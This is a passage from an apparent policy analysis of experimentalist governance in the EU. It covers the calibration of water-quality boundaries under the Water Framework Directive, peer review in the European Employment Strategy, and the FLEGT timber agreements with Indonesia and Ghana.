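Country A must raise its boundary from 0.60 to 0.625. The site at 0.62, which used to be good, becomes moderate, so the government now has to improve it. Multiplying the new boundary by the benchmark median of 0.87 converts it back to country A's original scale, where it is about 0.54.

The band exists because moving every country exactly to the average would force many changes too small to matter. Its width is partly conventional. The first round of intercalibration used 0.05 on either side of the average, which Willby and Birk call arbitrary. They proposed basing the band on the statistical uncertainty of the average whenever at least four countries took part. The guidance that the experts completed in 2011 instead set a limit of a quarter of a class, so that even the two most divergent countries could be no more than half a class apart. People often confused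 this limit with 0.05, but the two are equal only if the classes on either side of the boundary are on average 0.20 wide, and they were usually narrower. With classes 0.16 wide, the limit would be 0.04, and country A would have to raise its boundary to about 0.64.

### Strict countries and the average

A country can also fall outside the band because it is unusually strict. Willby and Birk are inconsistent about what happens then. In the caption to their illustration, a strict country is "required" to lower its boundary, but in their instructions for the final adjustment, such countries are "not compelled" to do so. The instructions are more specific, and they fit EU law better, since the EU treaties allow member states to keep stricter environmental protection than EU legislation requires. Under the proposal, then, strict countries could relax their boundaries, but only lenient ones had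 to move theirs.

Lenient countries had to move towards the average, but the average was only as good as the judgements that went into it. Most states had set their boundaries before they entered the exercise, generally by expert judgement and by dividing the scale into equal parts, without identifying a point at which the ecosystem begins to work differently. If most countries in a group had been lenient, the average would have been lenient too, and the calculation would not have shown this.

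As a safeguard against this, the 2011 guidance called for each group to describe the plants and animals that live in water of high and good status, so that people could check the agreed number against the directive's definition. According to Poikane and colleagues, very few groups completed these descriptions. They argue that the experts' focus on statistics obscured the ecology and made the results hard to explain to anyone else. People may pay to rid a lake of toxic algae, but they are less likely to pay to raise a ratio from 0.57 to 0.71. Experimentalist theory relies on outsiders to challenge comfortable bargains between officials, but few outsiders could have understood this one.

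### Why aligned boundaries still leave disagreements

Intercalibration removes bias, the tendency of one method to be stricter than another on average, but it leaves scatter, the differences between methods that vary in direction from site to site. Two countries can therefore agree exactly on where good status begins and still disagree about many individual rivers.

Willby and Birk illustrate this with two countries that have both adjusted their boundaries correctly. The standard error of prediction, which measures the scatter around the fitted line, is 0.11 for one and 0.19 for the other. If a site lies 0.10 above the boundary in the common view, and each method's results are normally distributed around that view, the more consistent method would wrongly place the site below good about 18 percent of the time, and the less consistent one about 30 percent.

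To measure agreement on individual sites, Willby and Birk use the kappa coefficient, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two methods agree on 80 percent of sites and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6. A related formula handles more than two methods. In Willby and Birk's example, five methods classify 300 cases as either good or worse than good. Kappa is 0.47 with the original boundaries. Moving the two outlying countries' boundaries to the edge of the band raises it to 0.52, and moving all five countries' boundaries to the average raises it to 0.55. Each figure has a margin of 0.03, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.55 is not significant.

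The example supports allowing a band, but it also shows that changing boundaries can achieve little. Even perfectly aligned boundaries leave kappa well below 0.7, the usual threshold for very good agreement. Reaching 0.7 would require correlations of at least 0.9 between pairs of methods, which Willby and Birk thought most of the groups could not achieve. To agree more closely, countries would have had to change how they sampled and scored their waters, giving up some of the freedom that intercalibration was meant to preserve.

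### What the exercise produced

The first round ended in 2008 with limited results. By 2013, after the second round, the groups had intercalibrated 230 methods from 28 countries, according to the main text of Poikane and colleagues' article (a summary table gives 240). The Commission published further decisions in 2018 and 2024 to fill gaps and take account of new methods. Each decision replaced the previous one, and the experts also rewrote the guidance. Measurement under the directive thus went through the full experimentalist cycle several times.

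The results are binding. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* (2024), member states must use the boundaries it lists. These are the figures for invertebrates in one type of Alpine river, small to medium-sized and running over limestone at high altitude:

| Country | Boundary between high and good | Boundary between good and moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.80 | 0.60 |
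| France | 0.605 | 0.354 |
| Germany | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Italy | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Slovenia | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The experts set these boundaries to represent about the same condition on indices that work differently, so the difference between the numbers doesn't mean that Italy demands water twice as clean as France does. Likewise, two countries with the same number on different indices could be applying different standards.

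The groups could not complete the comparison for some methods because the countries had no type of water in common, their methods responded to different pressures, or they assessed the water in fundamentally different ways. The decision lists these methods separately, but their boundaries are also binding. The Commission accepts that these boundaries fit the directive's definition of good status, but nobody has shown that they match other countries' boundaries. Readers of the official tables therefore have to check which list a method is on before using it to compare countries.

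The groups could sometimes adapt the directive's requirements as well. Those working on lake invertebrates left out abundance, which the directive calls for, because it varied too much to be informative. Larger changes were harder. Researchers argued that zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water, are essential to understanding how a lake works, but adding them to the directive would mean changing the law.

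A more serious problem was that some methods may not have detected human damage. Almost a third of the roughly 300 methods in the 2012 review had not shown a significant relationship between human pressure, such as pollution, and the biological response. Poikane and colleagues attribute part of this to natural variation and to the many pressures that act on European waters at once. Some of the methods also relied on small datasets, so a real response might have gone undetected. But a government cannot use a method that does not respond to pollution to judge whether its measures against pollution are working.

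Agreement between national indices is not evidence that they measure the right thing. If several indices all rose and fell with water temperature, for example, they would correlate well, pass the test and have their boundaries aligned. A comparison of methods therefore needs an outside check, such as whether the indices respond to human pressure. The directive did not explicitly require the groups to look for this response, but intercalibration led them to do so, and some built shared indices of pressure for the purpose.

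### What happened to the water

The directive set a deadline of 2015 for waters to reach good status and allowed extensions to 2027. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Water Framework Directive* (2025) assesses the plans of 20 member states, which contain about 97,000 bodies of surface water. Only 39.5 percent of these were in good ecological status or better, based on data up to 2021. The same countries had reported 39.1 percent six years earlier. Most governments said they did not expect all their waters to reach the goal by 2027.

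The European Environment Agency has slightly different figures and calls the trend a decline. It found 39.6 percent of waters in good status in 2021, based on 25 member states, against 40.5 percent for the same countries in 2015. Neither change means much, because between the two rounds of plans some governments redrew the boundaries of their water bodies, and many began monitoring waters whose condition had been unknown. The figures do show that the overall share of waters in good status barely changed in six years.

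Better monitoring can make a country's record look worse. Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia and Czechia all reported falls of more than 13 percent, which the Commission thinks may be largely due to better knowledge of waters that were already in poor condition. In the same report, the Commission praises the "huge progress" that intercalibration has brought, but says a remaining gap in harmonisation still makes countries' overall results hard to compare.

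Part of the reason is that governments don't always use the methods they have intercalibrated. The Commission found that they very often classified waters by expert judgement, or by extrapolating from similar waters, instead of monitoring them. The boundary for an Alpine river, which may be accurate to the third decimal place, doesn't help classify a river that nobody has sampled.

### The worst element decides

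Critics of the headline figure can point to how the directive combines results. Under its "one out, all out" rule, a body of water has good status only if every biological and chemical element that counts towards it is at least good. A lake with healthy plants and invertebrates is classed as moderate if its fish are in moderate condition.

The rule has a sound purpose, since averaging would let thriving algae make up for missing fish. But it hides partial progress. Phytoplankton, bottom-living plants and invertebrates have improved in lakes, and invertebrates have improved in rivers, but in many places the overall class has stayed the same because something else is still rated below good.

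It also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose a river is good in all four biological respects, and each test has a 90 percent chance of giving the correct result. If the errors are independent, the chance that the river passes all four tests is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A country that adds further tests, as the directive encourages, will fail more rivers even if the water has not changed.

The effect is clearest in chemical status, which the directive assesses separately from ecological status. Only 26.8 percent of surface waters were in good chemical status in 2021. The European Commission calculates that the figure would have been 81 percent without a group of widespread, long-lasting pollutants such as mercury, much of which is left over from the past or arrives through the air.

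The poor ecological results reflect real pressures on the water as well as the scoring rule. Only 10 percent of the water bodies that governments reported had no identified significant human pressure. Physical changes such as dams, drainage and straightened channels affected 57 percent, and pollution from farming affected 32 percent. Combining the scores differently would make the results look better and give credit for partial improvements, but it would not reduce these pressures.

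### Exemptions and farms

The directive also lets governments postpone or lower the goal. They may extend the deadline where improvement is technically difficult, disproportionately expensive or slow for natural reasons, and may set a less demanding objective where good status is infeasible or would cost too much. A government can therefore leave a river below good status for years without breaking the law. The river still counts as below good, so these exemptions do not directly change the 39.5 percent figure.

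Waters that people have built or heavily altered, such as canals and dammed rivers, have a separate goal called "good ecological potential", which takes account of the changes that flood protection, shipping or hydropower requires. About 17 percent of surface water bodies are in this category, with especially high shares in the Netherlands, Hungary, Germany and Belgium. Governments may use the intercalibrated boundaries to define this potential but need not. The Commission found that they define it in different ways and that some have not defined it for all these waters. These waters therefore have no fully common standard, and they include many of those that would be most expensive to restore. Even by the standards governments had set for themselves, only 16.8 percent of these waters in 16 member states had reached the goal.

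Farming is the clearest example of governments doing too little about a known problem. Fertiliser and manure wash into rivers and feed algae, which can use up the oxygen that other organisms need. Nutrient losses have fallen considerably since the 1990s, but progress has stalled. Most compulsory measures are ones that other EU laws or farm subsidy rules already require. Governments have relied on voluntary schemes for the rest, with weak results, probably partly because too few farmers joined, especially where pollution was worst. The Commission concludes that further progress needs "more radical measures", which it admits could be politically difficult.

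The ozone regime's technical committees concentrated on finding workable substitutes. The water experts put similar effort into measuring rivers, but governments did much less to find out how to clean them. Few member states have calculated how far their nutrient pollution must fall, and even fewer have reported whether their measures against it worked. Their plans often omit costs and funding sources, and many measures in the previous plans were never carried out, most often for lack of funding. Peer review could make a lenient country raise its boundary, but it was far less effective with a country that accepted the boundary and left its river below it.

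The directive also lacked a strong penalty default. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, and it began legal proceedings against those that were late with their river plans. Even so, seven member states had not submitted theirs by September 2023, eighteen months after the deadline. The directive has nothing like the ozone treaty's trade ban. To agree on a scale, biologists had to spend time and give up some methods they valued, but cleaning up the rivers would have cost farmers, power companies and taxpayers money. Comparable measurement made it harder for governments to deny that their waters were in poor condition, but did not by itself make them pay for improvement.

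In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the directive. In September 2026 several environmental groups complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, accusing the Commission of deciding on the revision without gathering the relevant evidence (Wetlands International Europe, *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman*, 2026). That month, Euractiv's *Von der Leyen songe à une nouvelle législation européenne sur l'eau* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission's president was thinking of dropping the revision in favour of a broader water law. The Commission would not confirm this. Its work programme for 2027 includes a "European water initiative", according to Hofmann's *Vereinfachen statt gestalten*, an analysis for a German federation of conservation groups.

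Meanwhile, the Commission is discussing water policy with the member states one at a time. It began this "structured dialogue" in November 2025 and plans to extend it to all of them. Germany was the first to finish, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Germany pledge stronger controls on pollution, water scarcity amid crises* (2026). Germany and the Commission signed a joint statement on 5 October 2026, less than fifteen months before the final deadline for good status.

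## The European Employment Strategy: peer review without sanctions

EU governments began to coordinate their employment policies in 1997 through the European Employment Strategy. They agreed on common goals, reported on what they had done and discussed one another's policies. A government that ignored the goals faced no fine, and the Commission could not take it to court, as it can for neglecting the Water Framework Directive. The strategy is therefore a good test of what peer review can do by itself.

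### From guideline to recommendation

National governments controlled employment policy, and their labour laws and welfare systems differed widely. The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 left them in control but required them to treat employment as "a matter of common concern". It also set up an annual cycle, which *The Peer-Review Meetings in the European Employment Strategy* (Sabato, 2012) describes in detail.

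In each round, national ministers first adopted guidelines in the Council. The first set, for 1998, had nineteen, on matters such as workers' skills and equal opportunities. Each government then wrote a national action plan. The Commission and the Council examined the plans, compared the countries' results in a joint report, and could make recommendations to individual governments. An Employment Committee helped run the process and develop its common indicators.

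For example, EU governments wanted half of all people aged 55 to 64 to have jobs by 2010. In 2003, 28 percent of this age group had jobs in Belgium and 69 percent in Sweden, according to the High Level Group's *Facing the challenge* (2004), an official review of EU economic policy. Belgium could choose its own remedy, such as retraining people or closing routes into early retirement, and describe it in its plan. The joint report could then compare Belgium's results with Sweden's, and the Council could recommend that Belgium do more. If Belgium still did little, the Council could repeat its recommendation in the next round.

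In March 2000, at a summit in Lisbon, EU leaders adopted a ten-year programme of economic reform. They named the employment strategy's way of working the Open Method of Coordination and extended it to other fields, such as social inclusion, where the EU had little power to legislate. At Lisbon and a year later in Stockholm, they also set 2010 employment targets of 70 percent for all people of working age, 60 percent for women and 50 percent for older workers.

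The participants revised the procedure as well as the goals, as experimentalist theory requires. After an evaluation in 2002, they cut the guidelines to ten and agreed to keep them stable for three years. In 2005 they merged the employment guidelines with the EU's economic guidelines. According to *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (Borrás and Radaelli, 2010), the 2005 reform also shifted the process towards bilateral dealings and left less room for governments to review one another.

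### A day and a half in the host country

Besides examining the national plans, governments held peer review meetings from 1999, each about one country's policy. Sabato reconstructs them from official documents and six interviews with people involved. These sources are good evidence of how the meetings were supposed to run, but they can't establish how much anyone learned from them.

Under the rules in force from 2005, a government that wanted to host a meeting sent the Commission a one- or two-page description of a policy it considered successful, such as a training scheme or a tax incentive. The Commission chose six proposals a year, looking especially for policies with evaluation results or monitoring data. Up to twelve other countries could attend each meeting. An independent expert from the host country wrote a paper on how the policy worked, what problems had arisen and whether it might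 work elsewhere. The visiting countries' experts replied in shorter papers at least a week before the meeting.

The meeting lasted a day and a half. Government officials and independent experts attended, along with Commission staff and the consultants who helped organise the programme, but no politicians. The host's expert and officials first presented the policy. The visitors then went to see it in operation, perhaps at a firm or a public office, where they could question staff and the people the policy was meant to help. After discussing it in small groups, they met again to consider whether they could use the policy at home.

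The consultants sent out a short summary within a week and a full one within four weeks. They posted the papers on a public website, and the Employment Committee received a brief report. The Commission encouraged the visiting officials to tell their colleagues what they had heard. The procedure, as Sabato describes it, did not require visiting governments to say whether they would adopt the policy or, if not, why.

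Letting hosts choose the subject also limited what participants could learn from the employment meetings. Hosts picked policies they were proud of. Their experts had to discuss difficulties, but a policy that had failed was unlikely to come up, and a government with a poor record could avoid attention by not volunteering. In the water working groups, by contrast, countries had to submit the methods they actually used, including some that proved lenient or unusable. If a network of AI institutes let its members choose what to present, they would hear about each other's best tests and seldom about the ones that had missed something.

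Even on these terms, governments were often reluctant to host. Some thought they had nothing good to show, and others did not want anyone to review their policies, so Commission officials resorted to "gentle persuasion". Countries sometimes attended as a favour to a host that was short of visitors. One government representative told Sabato that participants tried to be "urbane and polite" and that nothing awkward had ever happened. But some hosts did want advice on a policy they had just introduced, which is much closer to what Sabel and Zeitlin had in mind.

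### Who learned, and what

Casey and Gold (2005) studied the first three years of the meetings, examining whether the reviewers felt they had learned anything and whether they thought any part of the programmes would work in their own countries. They found little evidence of systematic learning or of serious efforts to copy other countries' practices. One possible reason was that the reviewers saw the cultural and institutional differences between countries as too large.

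Participants' opinions of a meeting are weak evidence of what their governments do later. But officials have little reason to understate the value of their own trips, so the negative answer deserves some weight. However, the study predates the 2005 rules, which gave participants clearer instructions and added follow-up activities. It is unclear from Sabato's account whether these changes helped.

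In a report for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, Borrás and Radaelli reviewed research on the Open Method across all policy fields. They began with 52 journal articles that other scholars had cited at least once, 19 of them on employment. Twenty-five of the 52 reported that information had spread or that learning had occurred, fourteen found only "cheap talk", meaning words without action, and eight found that national policies had converged. Fifteen reported no effect of these kinds. An article could count under more than one heading. Borrás and Radaelli warn that the sample may not represent the research as a whole.

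A review by Radaelli found some evidence of learning among the officials who met at EU level, limited evidence that governments learned from EU guidance, and almost none that the EU learned from innovations in the member states and their regions. Experimentalist governance depends on this last kind of learning.

### The 70 percent target

In the fifteen countries that set the target, the employment rate rose from 62.5 percent in 1999 to 64.3 percent in 2003, or about 0.45 percentage points a year. Reaching 70 percent by 2010 would have required a rise of about 0.8 points a year after 2003. In the enlarged EU of 27 countries, the rate reached about 66 percent in 2008 but fell to about 64 percent by 2010.

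The strategy missed its target, but that is weak evidence about whether peer review worked. An economic slowdown held back hiring in the early 2000s, and the financial crisis reversed the gains of the following years. Recession is only part of the explanation. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, points out that the EU was already far from many of its Lisbon targets before the crisis. The EU's average employment rate also fell by almost 1.5 percentage points when ten countries with lower average employment joined in 2004.

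Success would have been just as hard to interpret, because employment had been growing strongly since the mid-1990s, before the strategy existed, and it also depends on interest rates, public spending and national politics.

In 2004, rather than wait until 2010, EU leaders asked a group led by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, to review the whole Lisbon programme. The group concluded that the Open Method "has fallen far short of expectations". It blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination, conflicting priorities and, above all, a lack of political will. The European Commission repeated much of this diagnosis in its 2005 mid-term review. Early worries that a strategy based on peer pressure would lack enforcement power had to some extent come true, according to a commentary in *Kok group issues report on Lisbon strategy* (2004) from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working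 conditions.

Kok's group also criticized almost all governments for being well behind in turning EU directives into national law, although they had a legal duty to do so. Making the employment guidelines binding would not necessarily have produced the missing political will.

### Why governments could carry on as before

Kok's group wanted to put governments under more public pressure. The Lisbon programme had accumulated more than a hundred indicators, so almost every country could find one on which it came first. The group proposed that the Commission publish an annual league table based on fourteen of the indicators, praising countries that did well and castigating those that did badly. But governments vigorously rejected naming and shaming as a general way to monitor reform, according to Borrás and Radaelli. Ministers presumably also hesitated to criticise colleagues who would be reviewing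 them in turn. Governments rejected the league table for employment even though they have accepted public blacklists in the fight against money laundering.

A league table would also have had problems. In 2003 Denmark had the highest employment rate of the fifteen countries, at 75 percent, though its rate had fallen slightly since 1999. Spain was near the bottom at just under 60 percent, but its rate had risen fastest, by about 1.5 points a year. Ranking countries by employment rate would have favoured Denmark and embarrassed Spain, even though Spain had the more recent experience of getting people into work. The group saw this problem with the new member states and wanted to praise them for progress from a low base.

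The national plans often gave reviewers little to question, because a government could list what it was already doing under the headings of the guidelines. Borrás and Radaelli describe a study by the political scientist Sandra Kröger on the French and German plans for social inclusion, another field under the Open Method. The major reforms in both plans had begun before the process did, and only a small minority of the people involved in national policy knew that the plans existed. Kröger did find that the process brought more attention to subjects such as homelessness and excessive debt.

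Governments had also helped to write the goals. In *The Open Method of Coordination as a 'two-level game'* (2008), Milena Büchs argues that they try to shape the EU's common goals and then use them selectively at home. A national plan that fits the guidelines is therefore poor evidence that the guidelines influenced it, because the government may have shaped the guidelines to suit its own plans.

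Officials had to pass on what they learned in the committees and meetings to the people who made decisions. Sabato points out that their success depends on how senior they are, whether their ministry has a routine for reporting back, and which level of government runs the policy. Few outsiders were present who could also spread the ideas. Casey and Gold called the peer review a relatively exclusive process, and Borrás and Radaelli found that hopes of involving local and social groups in the Open Method had generally gone unfulfilled, with social inclusion a partial exception.

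The targets discouraged experiments. An employment rate counts a part-time job the same as a full-time one, and Kok's group acknowledged that part of the increase came from part-time and low-quality jobs. A government that put unemployed people through a year of training could expect no immediate improvement in its figure, however much the training helped them later. Borrás and Radaelli conclude that targets, prescriptions and monitoring from above hindered experiment, and that convergence suffered because there was no good way to deal with uncooperative governments. They recommend separating learning from convergence, using thematic reviews and databases of national policies for the first, and tighter reporting with independent evaluation of what governments report for the second.

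### Zeitlin's reply to the critics

Zeitlin replied in 2009 that many of the harshest critics, including Radaelli, had done no first-hand research on the method in action. He also complained that Kok's group had not systematically reviewed the evidence. A 2002 evaluation of the employment strategy and a 2003 task force chaired by Kok himself had both reached more favourable conclusions. Borrás and Radaelli's own figures lend Zeitlin some support, since 29 of their 52 articles contained no original data.

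Close studies of individual countries did find changes. According to Sabato's summary of work by Zeitlin and others, governments had begun to focus less on reducing unemployment and more on raising the share of people in work, and put more emphasis on helping people before they had been unemployed for long. These shifts were most marked in the newer member states. There is also evidence that the strategy contributed to specific reforms, including programmes to prevent unemployment and get people back to work in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. Zeitlin also found that ministries coordinated better with one another and with regional governments, and that more outside organisations took part in making policy. This last finding is in tension with Borrás and Radaelli's finding about participation.

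Detailed case studies are better evidence of influence than the employment rate, because researchers can trace an idea from an EU document into a national debate and see who used it. But the changes they find could still have other causes, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, was promoting its own jobs strategy at the time. Zeitlin also acknowledged that governments may exaggerate or hide the EU's influence for political reasons.

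This evidence shows that the strategy was more than talk. It also makes Kok's verdict on the method much weaker, because his group offered little evidence about how the process had worked inside the member states. Casey and Gold's criticism of the meetings is more convincing. They had studied the meetings directly, and the changes Zeitlin cites do not show that countries were adopting policies they had seen on their visits. Those changes also do not show much learning from below, since a ministry can adopt a concept such as "flexicurity", which combines flexible employment with security for workers, without any local employment office having influenced a guideline.

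Zeitlin's reply also does not address the complaint that governments could stay out of the exchange with little consequence. A rich country with settled policies could send an official to the meetings, file its plan and change nothing. Borrás and Radaelli cite research that links learning under the strategy to the conditions of EU membership in the Baltic countries, and to political and economic dependence on the EU in Spain and Poland. Some of these countries also had more to change, which may explain part of the learning. Still, of the countries in the employment strategy, their position was the most like that of the fishing states facing an American embargo.

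## The EU timber agreements: local legality standards tied to market access

Governments lost little by ignoring the European Employment Strategy, but in forestry the EU tried to give non-member countries a commercial reason to cooperate. Under its Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) plan of 2003, a country that exported tropical timber could work out its own definition of legal timber, prove that its exports met the definition, and get easier access to the European market in return. Ten countries concluded such agreements. Indonesia was the first to issue export licences, thirteen years after the plan, and Ghana was the second, after twenty-two years. The EU has since moved to end two of the other agreements.

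Objections from developing countries blocked a binding forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, and this failure led the EU to emphasize legality. A European ban on timber from badly managed forests would have met the same resistance and might have broken World Trade Organization rules. Zeitlin and Overdevest explain in *Experimentalist interactions* (2021) that the EU avoided both problems by asking exporting countries to respect their own laws. Every country shared the framework goal of legally harvested timber, but the laws of the country where the tree grew defined what counted as legal.

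### From forest law to export licence

Countries choose whether to enter a Voluntary Partnership Agreement, but it is binding once in force. The producer country's government first reviews its existing law with timber companies and civil society groups. The review covers taxes, working conditions and the rights of indigenous communities as well as forestry. The participants usually find gaps and contradictions, which the government promises to fix. They then write a legality grid, which lists each legal obligation with the evidence that would prove a company had met it, such as a receipt for a felling fee.

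The government must also build a system that tracks each log from the forest to the port. Officials check individual shipments. An independent auditor checks whether the whole system works, as do civil society monitors in most of the countries. A joint committee of EU and local representatives reviews progress, settles disputes and recommends changes, including changes to the definition of legal timber. The country can issue licences only when all of this is running.

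Countries used their freedom in different ways. *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, working paper 2012, journal article 2014) describes how the Republic of Congo wrote separate legality grids for natural forests and commercial plantations. Cameroon, which processed a lot of imported wood, focused on keeping its neighbours' illegal timber out of its supply chain.

Peer review is part of the experimentalist cycle, but, as Zeitlin and Overdevest acknowledge, the agreements have no formal version of it between countries. Officials and campaigners compared experiences at regular international meetings, but Ghana never had to defend its grid to Indonesia or Cameroon. It answered to a joint committee with the EU, which also supplied aid and controlled the market. The EU could demand answers, but it had no forest agency of its own struggling with the same problem.

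### How the Timber Regulation put pressure on exporters

Producer countries at first had good reason to hesitate over an agreement, because it meant years of difficult reform while their competitors could go on selling to Europe with no legality checks. In 2010 the EU adopted the Timber Regulation, which prohibited companies from putting illegally harvested timber on the EU market. It also required importers to exercise "due diligence", which meant finding out where the wood came from, assessing the risk that it was cut illegally, and reducing that risk. Importers could run their own system or use one from an approved monitoring organisation. Timber with a FLEGT licence needed no such checks, an advantage officials called the "green lane".

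Zeitlin and Overdevest describe the regulation as a penalty default because it added costs and risks to buying from countries without an agreement. The penalty was mild, since a timber exporter without a licence could still sell to any European importer willing to do the paperwork. The ozone treaty, by contrast, bars trade with most countries that stay outside it.

Its force also depended on national inspectors, and many EU governments were slow to appoint any. Enforcement improved after the European Commission began legal proceedings. Between the second half of 2017 and a similar period in 2018, the number of checks rose from 388 to 805 and the number of penalties from 5 to 65. Most cases concerned inadequate due diligence, which is much easier to prove than illegal felling on another continent. The inspectors also formed an expert group that compared national practices and reached common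 conclusions on disputed imports such as teak from Myanmar. The group's work was closer to peer review than anything the producer countries had.

An exporter could also sell elsewhere. In 2005 the EU bought 49 percent of the world's industrial wood imports, but only 24 percent of the imports from countries with a high risk of illegal logging, about the same share as China. The United States, Australia and South Korea later also banned illegal timber, and Japan adopted a weaker law. But according to Chatham House's *Tackling Illegal Logging and the Related Trade* (2015), the overall trade in illegal timber had not fallen in a decade, and China accounted for half of it.

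Ghana and Cameroon both signed before the EU adopted the regulation, although the 2003 plan had already threatened such a law. Overdevest and Zeitlin report that the number of concluded or nearly concluded negotiations rose sharply after the regulation was adopted. The threat probably helped persuade governments to negotiate, but it was much less effective at getting them to follow through after signing, since a government that signed and then stalled was no worse off than one that never signed.

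### Indonesia and Ghana

Indonesia signed its agreement in 2013 and began issuing licences in 2016, according to Chatham House's *Country Note Indonesia*. It based them on a national legality system that is compulsory for all its timber businesses. Ghana signed in November 2009 but did not issue its first licences until August 2025. Ghana took far longer, though these dates exaggerate the difference because Indonesia had already been negotiating for about six years when it signed.

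Zeitlin and Overdevest blame delays in the partner countries on corruption, weak administration and the difficulty of designing a working tracking system. Disputes over land and property rights, which the reviews exposed, slowed the work further. Zeitlin and Overdevest expected Ghana to start licensing in 2021, but the joint committee agreed on the last steps only in 2023, as Capacity4dev's *Global Gateway* reported. Ghana's parliament met the final legal requirement in July 2025, when it ratified 131 contracts giving companies the right to harvest timber.

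Ghana's licensing system went live on 15 August 2025, according to *Ghana Breaks New Ground in Forest Governance* (EEAS, 2025), a joint statement by Ghana's Forestry Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. Five companies received the first six licences, for shipments to Italy, Germany and Estonia (bne IntelliNews, *Ghana becomes first African nation to export legal timber to EU*, 2025). The EU's import controls for the scheme took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria. Importers of covered products must now enter a licence in their customs declarations unless an exemption applies.

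### Whether illegal logging fell

In 2012 Overdevest and Zeitlin wrote that the agreements were already measurably reducing illegal logging in countries that were preparing for them. This claim relied on research published in 2010, six years before any country issued a licence. Their 2016 working paper, *Experimentalism in Transnational Forest Governance*, reported measurable declines in Indonesia and Ghana.

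The best-known estimates from that time come from Chatham House (2010), a British research institute, which combined surveys with a method called wood-balance modelling:

logging beyond the agreed harvest = total consumption − legal supply

The method is useful because illegal loggers do not report what they cut, but it is sensitive to errors. If a hypothetical country consumes 10 million cubic metres of wood and has a legal supply of 8 million, the estimated illegal harvest is 2 million. If true consumption is 5 percent higher, the true illegal harvest is 2.5 million, 25 percent more than the estimate.

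*Illegal timber production falls 22%*, in the trade journal TTJ, gives the report's estimates that illegal logging fell over the decade by 75 percent in Indonesia, 50 percent in Cameroon and 50 to 75 percent in the Brazilian Amazon. An error of a few percent in the totals would not explain falls this large. But Brazil has no agreement with the EU, and its illegal logging fell about as much as in the two countries that later signed one, so the estimates can't show that preparing for an agreement caused the decline. Even in Indonesia, 40 percent of harvesting was still illegal, the report's author told the journal in TTJ's *Battles won in war on illegal logging*.

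### The dispute over Ghana

Overdevest and Zeitlin's findings on participation are stronger support for their case for the agreements. In *Experimentalism in transnational forest governance* (2018), they examined how Indonesia and Ghana put their agreements into practice. Their central finding is that the agreements strengthened domestic campaign groups. The EU insisted that these groups take part and monitor the results, so people who knew the forests could expose problems, hold officials to account and help devise provisional solutions. In Ghana, they could raise complaints on the joint committee in front of EU representatives, which put pressure on the authorities to respond.

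Hansen, Rutt and Acheampong (2018), in *‘Experimental’ or business as usual?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reviewed the research on Ghana's forests and drew on 160 interviews with people involved in the sector. They accept that the agreement created new forums for debate, made the allocation of timber rights more transparent and improved the enforcement of companies' obligations to local communities. But they argue that it did not change who owned the trees or how the profits were divided, and so helped stabilise the system it was supposed to reform.

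Under Ghanaian law at the time, the state granted logging rights to native trees even on farmers' land. Farmers could claim compensation for damaged crops but received nothing from the sale of the timber. Companies had to provide benefits to nearby communities, but the rules capped these at 5 percent of the felling fee, and the government had not updated that fee, although its own regulations required it to. Stricter enforcement made communities more likely to receive these benefits, but the amounts remained very small.

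The domestic market was a bigger problem for the tracking system. In a policy brief, *European Union Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) Voluntary Partnership Agreement* (2018), Hansen and colleagues estimate that Ghanaians probably used twice as much timber as the country exported, and that chainsaw operators working illegally cut 85 percent of the domestic share. On these figures, the illegal operators' share of Ghana's whole timber harvest was

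0.85 × 2/3 = 0.57

A system that tracks legal wood from the stump to the port could not track more than half of the trees being felled. The government planned to let some operators work legally on off-cuts and low-value timber that companies had rejected, but this wood could meet only a fraction of demand. The government also drafted a policy on public purchases of timber, which had not taken effect by 2018.

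Overdevest and Zeitlin studied the process, asking who could raise a problem and whether anyone had to answer, while Hansen and colleagues studied the distribution of rights and money. Neither team measured the condition of the forests. Most of both accounts can be true, because a process can become more open without changing who owns the trees.

They do conflict over whether the process solved problems, and on this Hansen and colleagues have the stronger case. The campaigners they interviewed praised the talks, while people in the timber industry and in forest communities generally felt excluded, so a researcher's impression would depend on whom they asked. The agreement also started from existing national law, which made it acceptable to the Ghanaian government but meant that a company could follow the law and receive a licence for a tree whose grower got nothing.

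Some evidence since 2018 supports the optimists. According to Fern's *Ghana's FLEGT licences are here!* (2025), pressure from civil society led Ghana to abolish special logging permits that ministers had handed out, and communities have spent their share of the revenue on schools and teachers' housing. Fern, a forest campaign group that helped apply that pressure, also credits the process with reducing illegal logging and deforestation, but gives no figures. But the parliamentary vote that opened the way to licensing also confirmed companies' contracts under the concession system that Hansen and colleagues had criticised.

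### A new test for imported timber

In 2023, while Ghana was completing its system, the EU adopted the Deforestation Regulation to replace the Timber Regulation. The new regulation requires timber to be legal and also to come from land that has not been deforested since the end of 2020. Legal timber can fail the second requirement, because a country's law may allow a landowner to clear a forest for farming.

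The EU has postponed the regulation twice. Large companies must now comply from 30 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation*. Small firms have until 30 June 2027, but the accounting firm EY (2026) notes that this extension excludes products the Timber Regulation already covered. In July 2026 the Commission adopted further measures on which products fall under the law, as EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reported. At the end of October the December date still stood, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

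Under the new law, a FLEGT licence still proves that timber is legal, but importers must check separately for deforestation. If the law starts to apply on schedule, Ghana's green lane will have lasted less than fifteen months, after almost sixteen years of work. Ghana also promised to send only licensed timber to the EU once its system was running. Ghanaian companies must therefore keep meeting a requirement that exporters in countries without an agreement do not face, for a smaller advantage than the EU originally offered.

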